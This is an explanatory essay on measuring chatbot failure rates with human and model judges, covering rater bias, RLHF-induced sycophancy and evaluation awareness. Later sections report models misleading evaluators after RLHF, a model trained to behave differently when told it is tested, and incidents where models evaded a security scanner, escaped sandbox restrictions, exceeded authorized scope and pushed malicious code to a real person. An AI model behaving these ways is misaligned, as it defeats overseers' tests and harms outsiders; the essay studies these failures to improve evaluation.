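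If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, its 500 human and 10,000 judge labels would give an estimate about as precise as 6,000 human labels would. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to recover part of this gain by restricting the error rates to a plausible range. They find the failure rate, detection rate and false alarm rate that make all the labels most probable, keeping the last two within that range. Without the restriction, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

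Their ranges are 75% Bayesian intervals for the two error rates, calculated from the same human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Treating the judge's more and less confident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%, mostly when human labels were scarce.

The restriction can also introduce a bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues show that mistakes about the false alarm rate matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the team skips calibration and assumes a false alarm rate of 6%, when the true rate is 5%. With 10,000 judge labels, in about 83% of studies it would certify a chatbot that fails exactly 10% of the time. A low average error is a reasonable aim for tracking a chatbot's progress, but it doesn't limit false certification, so PPI++ with enough human labels is safer for a certificate.

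### Panels of judges

Adding more judges improves the correlation with people by an amount that depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of judges, just as related prompts reduce the effective sample size. Three equally noisy judges are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones if the correlation between their errors is 0.16, and about 1.1 if it is 0.82. Gao and colleagues simulated both levels, and their intervals kept the stated coverage with the highly correlated judges because that coverage comes from the random human checks.

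Combining a panel's verdicts also requires human labels. The most flexible approach is a table with one row for every pattern of verdicts, such as "judges 1 and 4 reject, the rest accept", showing how often humans label outputs with that pattern as failures. Seven judges giving yes/no verdicts can produce 128 patterns, so 500 human labels average about four per pattern, and some patterns will have none.

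*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler methods, such as a weighted average of the verdicts. It used seven judges, four datasets and 20 to 800 human labels to fit each method. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The tables that did best on separate validation data usually used fewer than seven judges, often only two or three.

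Tables did best when Zhu and colleagues constructed labels that depended on a particular combination of six judges' verdicts. The table's squared error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the patterns of verdicts. A team should therefore start with a simple average and use something more complicated only if it does better on fresh human labels. Those labels can't be reused for the final correction. Arawjo warns that even informally adjusting a judge's prompt after looking at the labelled responses makes the judge's errors seem smaller than they are.

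### What the human labels have to be

All these corrections need human labels on responses chosen by a known random process. If people label only flagged responses, the team learns about false alarms but not missed failures. If they skip long or confusing responses, the team measures the judge only on the easy ones. Reusing old labels with the inversion relaxes the requirement slightly. The share of failures can differ between the old and new responses, but the old good responses must still be typical of the new good ones, and the old bad responses of the new bad ones.

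The methods also treat the human labels as true. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, and Kim states that the planning formula does not cover unreliable raters. Using human labels to correct a good judge's results can therefore make them worse. If raters overlook a subtly wrong drug dose and the judge catches it, the team counts the judge's flag as a false alarm and subtracts similar flags from the total.

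No number of judge labels reduces the error caused by differences between human raters. If only three people supplied the 500 human labels, differences in their leniency could add a standard error of about 3.5 points. PPI++ reduces only the rest of the standard error, from 1.3 points to 0.9.

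## Errors that raters share

Hiring more raters averages out differences in leniency, but it doesn't remove a mistake that they all make. If a chatbot states a wrong drug dose fluently and confidently, a tenth rater may miss the error for the same reason the first nine did.

### Why agreement can rise as labels get worse

Suppose every response has one correct label, leaving honest disagreement aside, and each rater is wrong on 20% of responses. If five raters make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are:

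$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} \approx 5.8\%.$$

If five raters each misjudge the same 20% of responses, their majority vote is also wrong on 20%, and the four extra raters add no accuracy. Real panels probably fall between this case and fully independent errors. For instance, all five raters might misjudge the same 10% of responses, while each errs independently on 11% of the rest.

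| How raters err | Agreement between two raters | Wrong majority, 5 raters | Wrong majority, 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 68% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| Some responses fool everybody | 82% | 11% | 10% |
| Always together | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Each rater's accuracy is the same in all three rows, but raters agree most in the row where the majority is most often wrong. Adding prompts doesn't correct shared errors either, just as enlarging a biased sample doesn't remove its bias.

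### Estimating accuracy without correct labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), studying errors in patients' records, showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their method is a latent-class model, which sorts items into classes that nobody observes directly. For LLM outputs, these classes are "failure" and "acceptable".

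For yes/no labels, each rater $r$ has a detection rate $D_r$ and a false alarm rate $F_r$. If the failure rate is $\theta$, the chance that three raters all reject a response is

$$\theta\,D_1D_2D_3 + (1-\theta)\,F_1F_2F_3,$$

and the other seven patterns of verdicts have similar formulas. The eight frequencies add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent facts, which is just enough to find the seven unknowns. (One also has to assume that raters do better than chance, or the two classes could swap names.) The computer finds the answer by repetition:

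1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each response's true label.
2. Estimate the failure rate and every rater's error rates from those guesses.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each response is a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

Suppose 5% of responses are failures, and each rater rejects 90% of failures and 2% of acceptable responses. A response then has a 92% chance of being a failure if two of three raters reject it, and a 2% chance if only one does. When raters differ in skill, the method gives more weight to the better ones, whereas a majority vote weights them all equally.

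Multiplying the rates is only valid if raters err independently once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and a simplified, though very useful, version of reality. To see how the assumption can be wrong, suppose the chatbot fails 10% of the time. Half the failures are obvious, and each rater catches 90% of them. The other half are subtly wrong doses that look like good responses to all the raters, so each rater rejects only 2% of them, the same share as they reject of good responses.

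Every pattern of verdicts then has the same expected frequency as if the chatbot failed 5% of the time and raters caught 90% of failures. Fitting the model therefore gives estimates of 5% and 90%, when the true values are 10% and 46%. Collecting more labels makes these wrong estimates more precise, and no test of the model's fit can detect the error, because the fit is perfect. With five or more raters, a team can detect some kinds of dependence, but not this kind.

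Shared false alarms cause the opposite error. If all the raters dislike clumsy phrasing, the model will count clumsy but correct responses as failures.

### Confidence, formatting and flattery

Confident wording misleads many raters at once. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers checked 1,500 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, for several kinds of error. Some of the texts came from models with hidden instructions to write assertively, and others from models with hidden instructions to write cautiously. Hosking and colleagues then labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error, as an estimate of the truth.

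The crowd workers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers' own labels, which the researchers admit are not strictly unbiased, showed fewer. A team that relied on the crowd's labels would have picked the less accurate style of writing.

Length and formatting also go with approval. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena. After allowing for other features of presentation, bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning. *RSI Arena* (2026) likewise found that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Like Arena's default leaderboard since May 2025, it adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold text by adding them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

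$$\text{log-odds that } i \text{ beats } j = r_i - r_j + \gamma\cdot(z_i - z_j),$$

where $r$ is a model's score, $z$ describes the style of its answer and $\gamma$ is the estimated pull of each feature. The adjustment removes everything that goes with style, whether or not it deserves to go. An answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the user needed. Votes alone can't separate that from padding, and someone has to check the content.

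Flattery is harder to correct for because raters enjoy it, and they can rate it highly even when it is likely to lead to a worse outcome. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of their behaviour. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated the responses 9% higher in quality but were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In two further experiments with invented conflicts, willingness was 21% and 28% lower with endorsement. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and it measured intentions more than actions.

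Researchers disagree about how common this bias is in ordinary labelling. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to measure how strongly responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

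The gaps differed much more when users made moral claims that the judge considered invalid. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. This bias therefore depends on who is labelling and what they think their task is, so one can't measure it once and subtract it.

### Experts, crowd workers and models

Experts can catch errors that most crowd workers don't know enough to notice. When specialists reviewed answers to scholarly questions for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), several worried about false statements that sounded plausible enough to mislead non-experts. Crowd workers can also differ widely from experts on softer subjects. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers' ratings of empathy had a median weighted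 kappa of only 0.33 with experts' ratings and were too generous.

Self-described expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on what the word "they" referred to in a text. Crowd workers who described themselves as English-language experts were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for local students, but the samples were too small for the difference to be significant. The researchers also had to exclude 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93, compared with $69 for the students.

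On some tasks, models now match expert labels better than crowd workers do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labeled texts from published social science studies, using the studies' own instructions. Models agreed with the original human coders about as well as those coders agreed with each other, on both easy and hard tasks. The crowd workers consistently agreed less with the original coders.

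Errors that raters share are a problem for any test that treats human labels as correct. Suppose binary labels are right 92% of the time and a model is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. The model matches the labels on only 88.6% of items, so it looks less accurate than it is. A model that copied all the raters' mistakes and made no others would score 100%, although it would be right only 92% of the time.

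*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked items on which GPT-4o or o3-mini had disagreed with human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 supposed errors and 10 of o3-mini's 35. Because the recheck covered only disagreements, it couldn't find cases where the annotators and a model agreed on a wrong label, which inflate the model's score.

### Labels written by language models

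Some raters take their labels from a chatbot. Those who use the same chatbot repeat its mistakes, so they agree with each other more.

The best estimate so far of how often online workers use AI is fairly reassuring. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of their 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1% of submissions. The rate did not detectably rise over more than three years. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

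About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen because it covers only open-ended questions. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI. The study could underestimate AI use by missing other chatbots, which most of these workers also had, but it selected people who used ChatGPT every week, which pushes the estimate up.

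The choice of platform seems to matter far more than any of this. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey asked for written answers, and raters have less reason to ask a chatbot for a yes/no label. But if 80% of labels did come from one model, and three raters judged each response, at least two of them would submit that model's label about 90% of the time. If only 1% of labels came from the model, this would happen on 0.03% of responses.

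Researchers often can't tell which situation they are in. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen responses that they believed a model had written. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.)

A team that checks a model judge against such labels is partly measuring how well one model agrees with another. Simple countermeasures have mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced AI use, but data quality got worse.

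### When the model was trained on approval

The discussion so far has assumed that raters' weaknesses are constant and that the chatbot makes the errors they miss only by chance. Training can make those errors more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences, fit a reward model that predicts them, and adjust the chatbot so that its responses score highly. If people overlook certain errors, the reward model learns not to penalize them.

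Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this affects agreement with a user's false belief. In the idealized version of the training, the probability of each response $y$ becomes proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. Say that a chatbot endorses the false belief 20% of the time, and that people prefer an endorsement to a correction 60% of the time, or by odds of 1.5 to 1. If all endorsements earn one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $1.5^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the chatbot endorses the belief 27% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ it does so 65% of the time. A mild preference among raters becomes a strong habit in the model.

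Under the same formula, false agreement falls if people prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. The models tended to score the agreeing responses higher on 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased false agreement on those questions and decreased it on the others.

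Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models on two tasks and compared them before and after training. In one task, the model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it.

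| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers caught before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Reading, from judgements on the same kind of task | +6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Programming, from two very simple tests | +14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. In the reading task, evaluators caught fewer than half of the trained models' wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test the evaluators wrote. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators became less accurate, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

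These models are old and very small by current standards, and the sizes of the drops may not carry over to today's chatbots, but the consequence for certification doesn't depend on the exact sizes. Suppose the chatbot in the running example really fails 15% of the time, and its raters never raise false alarms. If they catch 53% of failures, they will reject about 32 of 400 responses, and the chatbot will not pass the test for a 10% threshold, which allows 29 rejections. If training lowers their detection rate to 30%, they will reject about 18, and the chatbot will pass comfortably even though it still fails 15% of the time.

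Correcting for missed failures with the old version's detection rate doesn't fix the test, because the corrected failure rate is only 8.5%. Keeping the test's raters separate from the people who supplied the training data isn't enough either. Chatbot Arena's voters and Wen and colleagues' evaluators were different groups doing different tasks, but a model trained on the voters' preferences still misled the evaluators.

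### Which remedies find shared errors

Planted items with known answers are inexpensive and catch raters who aren't paying attention, but easy ones show little else. When one response belonged to a different prompt, crowd workers in an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues gave it the lower rating more than 97% of the time, yet crowd workers from the same site still missed many factual errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) chose its test questions from items on which people had agreed very strongly. This is a sensible check that raters understand the task, but it excludes difficult cases by design. To measure how often raters catch wrong doses, a team has to plant wrong doses, preferably ones the current chatbot wrote. If raters catch 60 out of 100, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 50% to 69%.

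Expert review can find missed failures only if it includes responses that nobody flagged. Suppose an expert reviews a random 100 of the 368 accepted responses in the running example and finds five failures. That implies about 18 failures among all the accepted responses. If the 32 rejections were right, the estimated failure rate in the sample rises from 8% to 12.6%. The interval is wide, roughly 9.5% to 18.4%, but the estimate accounts for errors that no number of extra crowd workers would have revealed, though not for errors that the experts share with the crowd.

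The evidence that more time helps raters is indirect, because Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit. Their reading evaluators used the full three minutes on both versions of the model, and the correct answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, so longer checks probably help. However, the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. Their tests were too simple and missed errors that the full sets, which averaged 34 tests per problem, exposed.

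Critiques written by a model could point raters to errors they would otherwise miss, but they can also mislead. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by a model, for or against an answer, shifted people's judgements of how plausible that answer was, so a changed judgement doesn't show that a critique helped. Testing whether critiques help requires comparing raters' accuracy with and without them on items with known answers, including good responses that the model criticizes. If every rater reads the same critique, its mistakes become a new source of shared error.

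Checking labels against later outcomes is the most convincing remedy when possible. Code can be checked almost immediately. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual rather than apparent correctness, the models got more answers right and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Advice is much harder to check, because its effects may take months to appear and nobody knows what would have happened with different advice. Random assignment, which Cheng and colleagues used, solves the second problem. For example, a developer could randomly assign users who want advice about a quarrel to one of two versions of a chatbot, then ask them a month later whether they had settled it, not whether they had liked the response.

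## Behaviour outside the test

Even perfect human labels describe only the responses a chatbot gave in a test. Users will send other prompts and get other responses, so a certificate is useful to them only if the failure rate in actual use is close to the rate in the test. A better sampling frame for prompts reduces the difference between the two rates, but some can remain if the model responds differently when a prompt looks like a test.

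### How far the failure rate can move

Let $P$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the test, and $Q$ the distribution in real use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set $S$ of prompt–response pairs:

$$d = \max_S |P(S) - Q(S)|.$$

It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If raters judge responses the same way in both settings, then

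$$|\theta_{\text{use}} - \theta_{\text{test}}| \le d.$$

This is because both failure rates are averages of the same quantity, the chance that a random rater rejects a given response to a given prompt. That chance lies between 0 and 1, so moving a share $d$ of the probability from some prompt-response pairs to others changes the average by at most $d$.

Suppose the tested failure rate is 2% and the distance is 0.1. In the worst case, ten of every hundred responses change from acceptable in the test to unacceptable in real use, and the failure rate rises to 12%. Sampling error adds to this. In the running example, the upper limit of 10.6% on the tested rate would become a limit of 20.6% on the rate in use. With a distance of 0.1, no number of labels can certify a failure rate below 10% in use, because the rate could be 10% even if the tested rate were zero.

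Nobody can calculate $d$ exactly for real conversations, but a team can show that it is large by using a detector that flags transcripts as tests. $d$ is at least the share of test transcripts flagged minus the share of real ones flagged. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test "evaluation", compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Since $d$ is therefore at least about 0.93, the bound allows almost any failure rate in use.

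The distance is less alarming than it sounds because it also counts harmless differences. The detector relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, and a chatbot may fail just as often with these cues as without them. A large distance shows only that the test results alone can't rule out a large change in the failure rate.

### What a finite test cannot identify

Many people want to know whether a model is disposed to behave well, not only how often it fails. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses when a test can show this.

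In this analysis, an evaluation regime is a finite test procedure and the exchanges it can produce. An alignment hypothesis describes how the model would behave in every possible exchange, including those nobody tests. Each hypothesis implies a policy $\pi(a \mid h, z)$, the probability that the model takes action $a$ after exchange $h$ when it has received signal $z$. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that is statistically related to the test. The signal might be a sentence in the instructions or unusually tidy formatting, and the model doesn't have to understand it.

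The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of exchanges.
2. Policies can depend on the signal.
3. Two hypotheses exist that imply the same behaviour in the tested exchanges and different behaviour elsewhere.

No test within that regime can therefore tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of a recorded exchange is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies, averaged over the signal. The replies have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so every dataset the test could produce is equally probable under both.

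Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. Guardrails mark the bridge in every test layout but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 test episodes. The first failed 0.009% of the time in testing and 0.024% in deployment, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in testing and 48% in deployment. A handful of test episodes without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, which no number of additional episodes with guardrails would have done.

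#### The Llama demonstration

Santos-Grueiro also trained such a switch into Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output "REFUSE" when the instructions stated that it was under evaluation and "COMPLY" when they described real deployment. On new prompts with the original instructions, it chose the right label every time. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%).

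After rewording, two thirds of the outputs contained neither label. Of the 960 that contained one, 959 were "REFUSE", whichever setting the instructions described. The model had apparently learned to react to particular words and not to the idea of being tested. The experiment shows that a model can pass a test perfectly and behave differently outside it. Santos-Grueiro also offers it as a reply to the objection that training favours simple, unconditional behaviour. I don't think it supports that reply, because the model was explicitly trained to switch its behaviour, and ordinary training might rarely produce such a switch.

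Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. It doesn't imply that testing is useless, that well-behaved models are deceptive, or that benchmarks are invalid. If one could rule out enough hypotheses on other grounds, a test could identify the right one.

### Which part needs awareness of testing

The proof does not use the second assumption. Two chatbots that ignore all signs of testing could still give the same responses to 400 prompts and differ on the next one. Santos-Grueiro notes that this kind of underdetermination is familiar from software testing and the philosophy of science. If the 400 prompts are a random sample of real use, the team can still estimate the failure rate, because the untested prompts had the same chance of selection. The team does not need to know how the chatbot would respond to any particular one.

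Awareness of testing can defeat that remedy. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time when it detects signs of a test and 15% of the time otherwise. It detects them in 90% of test items, and wrongly in 5% of real conversations. If $a$ and $b$ are those two shares, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the failure rates with and without detection, then

$$\theta_{\text{use}} - \theta_{\text{test}} = (a-b)(f_0-f_1) = 0.85 \times 14 \text{ points} = 11.9 \text{ points}.$$

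The chatbot's failure rate is 2.4% in testing and 14.3% in use. It would almost always pass the running example's test for a 10% threshold, even if the team had copied the test prompts at random from real conversations. Testing it on a million prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the 2.4% rate.

The gap between behaviour in tests and in real use disappears if the model recognizes tests but doesn't react to them, or if it can't tell the two settings apart. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for the second case. If $I$ is the information that the signal carries about the setting, the total variation distance between the model's actions in the two settings is at most $\sqrt{2I}$. To guarantee a distance below 0.1 with this bound, the signal must carry less than 1% of the information needed to identify the setting with certainty. This is a demanding standard. However, information about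 the setting only makes a difference in behaviour possible and doesn't show that there is one.

The team's confidence interval for the chatbot's failure rate in the test remains valid, because all the hypotheses that the test can't separate imply the same rate there. But the theorem limits what the team can conclude about how the chatbot behaves under other conditions, or why it behaves as it does.

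### Evidence that models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

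A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided the models answer honestly. Developers also look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5 reports significantly more of them than in earlier models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says the model's awareness of evaluation is "not always verbalized", and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about testing is not evidence that it is unaware.

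It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a "compliance gap" above 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which remarks about testing had little effect. The size of the effect seems to vary a lot between models, so evaluators have to measure it for each one.

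#### The UK incident

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person outside the exercise. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then placed eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. However, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the apparent improvement is better alignment and how much is better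 recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how far test recognition, rather than improved training, explains the change.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its targets are simulated may take actions it would avoid in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the simulated runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, since Mythos 5 described its target as simulated while attacking a real person.

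In a different test of whether models exceed their authorized scope, OpenAI found that Astra did so in 0% of cases and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. In AISI's scenarios, Astra had the higher rate, at 32% compared with 7% for Sol. The tests counted different actions, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither Astra figure measures how often it oversteps in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

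### Labelling real use

A team can avoid much of this problem by labelling a random sample of responses that real users received, chosen after the chatbot has answered so that the selection can't influence the answer. Any signals the chatbot reacts to are then ones present in real use. However, some users will already have received the failures the team finds, and rare failures still require a very large sample.

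Replaying real conversations with a new model gives an earlier estimate. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of its replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. This is far better than the result for traditional tests, but it doesn't put an upper limit on $d$, because a better detector might find a difference.

Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because the tools' output depends on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate that output. They then showed a discriminator model pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked it which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the discriminator would choose the simulated continuation 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had more information, including a copy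 of the original code and records of past tool responses.

The team also has to repeat its study after each change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Checking on a fixed schedule as well makes sense, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's release period than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt during those periods may explain some of this variation. Small checks reliably detect only large changes. With 400 random responses before a change and 400 after it, the team has 80% power to detect a rise in the failure rate from 8% only if the new rate is at least about 14%.

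#### Evidence from inside the model

Developers can also look in a model's activations for awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of six models, and it separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The theorem does not apply to such evidence, because two models with identical outputs may compute them in different ways. Santos-Grueiro recommends it for this reason but does not claim that current tools can guarantee anything.

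Human raters can help check whether the signal matters. A developer could run the same 400 prompts twice, once normally and once with the internal signal suppressed, and show raters both sets of responses without telling them which is which. If the number of failures rose from 8 to 24, that would suggest the normal test understates the model's failure rate. The comparison isn't conclusive, since suppressing the signal might damage the model in other ways or leave other signals in place. Outside evaluators usually can't run it, because they don't have access to the model's weights.

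### Why long tasks have to be labelled whole

An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a task, and a label on one reply is weak evidence of the outcome. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared during internal use of a model built for long tasks. In one task, the model spent an hour finding a way around its environment's restrictions, where earlier models had given up. In another, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. A rater who saw the steps one at a time might accept them all because, as OpenAI notes, each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

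Even if raters can recognize every bad step, the share of bad steps doesn't determine the share of bad tasks. Suppose each task has 200 steps and 0.1% of all steps are bad. If no task has more than one bad step, 20% of tasks contain one. If the bad steps all fall in tasks where every step is bad, only 0.1% of tasks contain any.

Sampling steps at random also favours long tasks. If half of an agent's tasks take 10 steps and half take 200, about 95% of sampled steps come from the long ones. To estimate how often tasks fail, a team should sample whole tasks at random and decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as any unauthorized action during the task.

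Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. Because it counts runs, the sample size is 43 however many actions each run contained. If these were a random sample of such runs, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 11% to 35%.

Evaluators need to watch an agent carry out a whole task, because its answers about what it would do may not match what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 in simulation from just before its attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. Raters who labelled only its answers would have approved of most of them.

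Raters also need to see a record of what the agent did, not just the agent's account of it. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A person reading that reasoning could make the same mistake.

Reviewing whole tasks takes a long time. If each takes an hour, 400 labels take 400 hours. A team that has time for only 30 and finds no failures has an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. An automated monitor can flag suspicious tasks for people to check first, but people also have to check a random sample of the rest, as they do when a model judge flags tasks.
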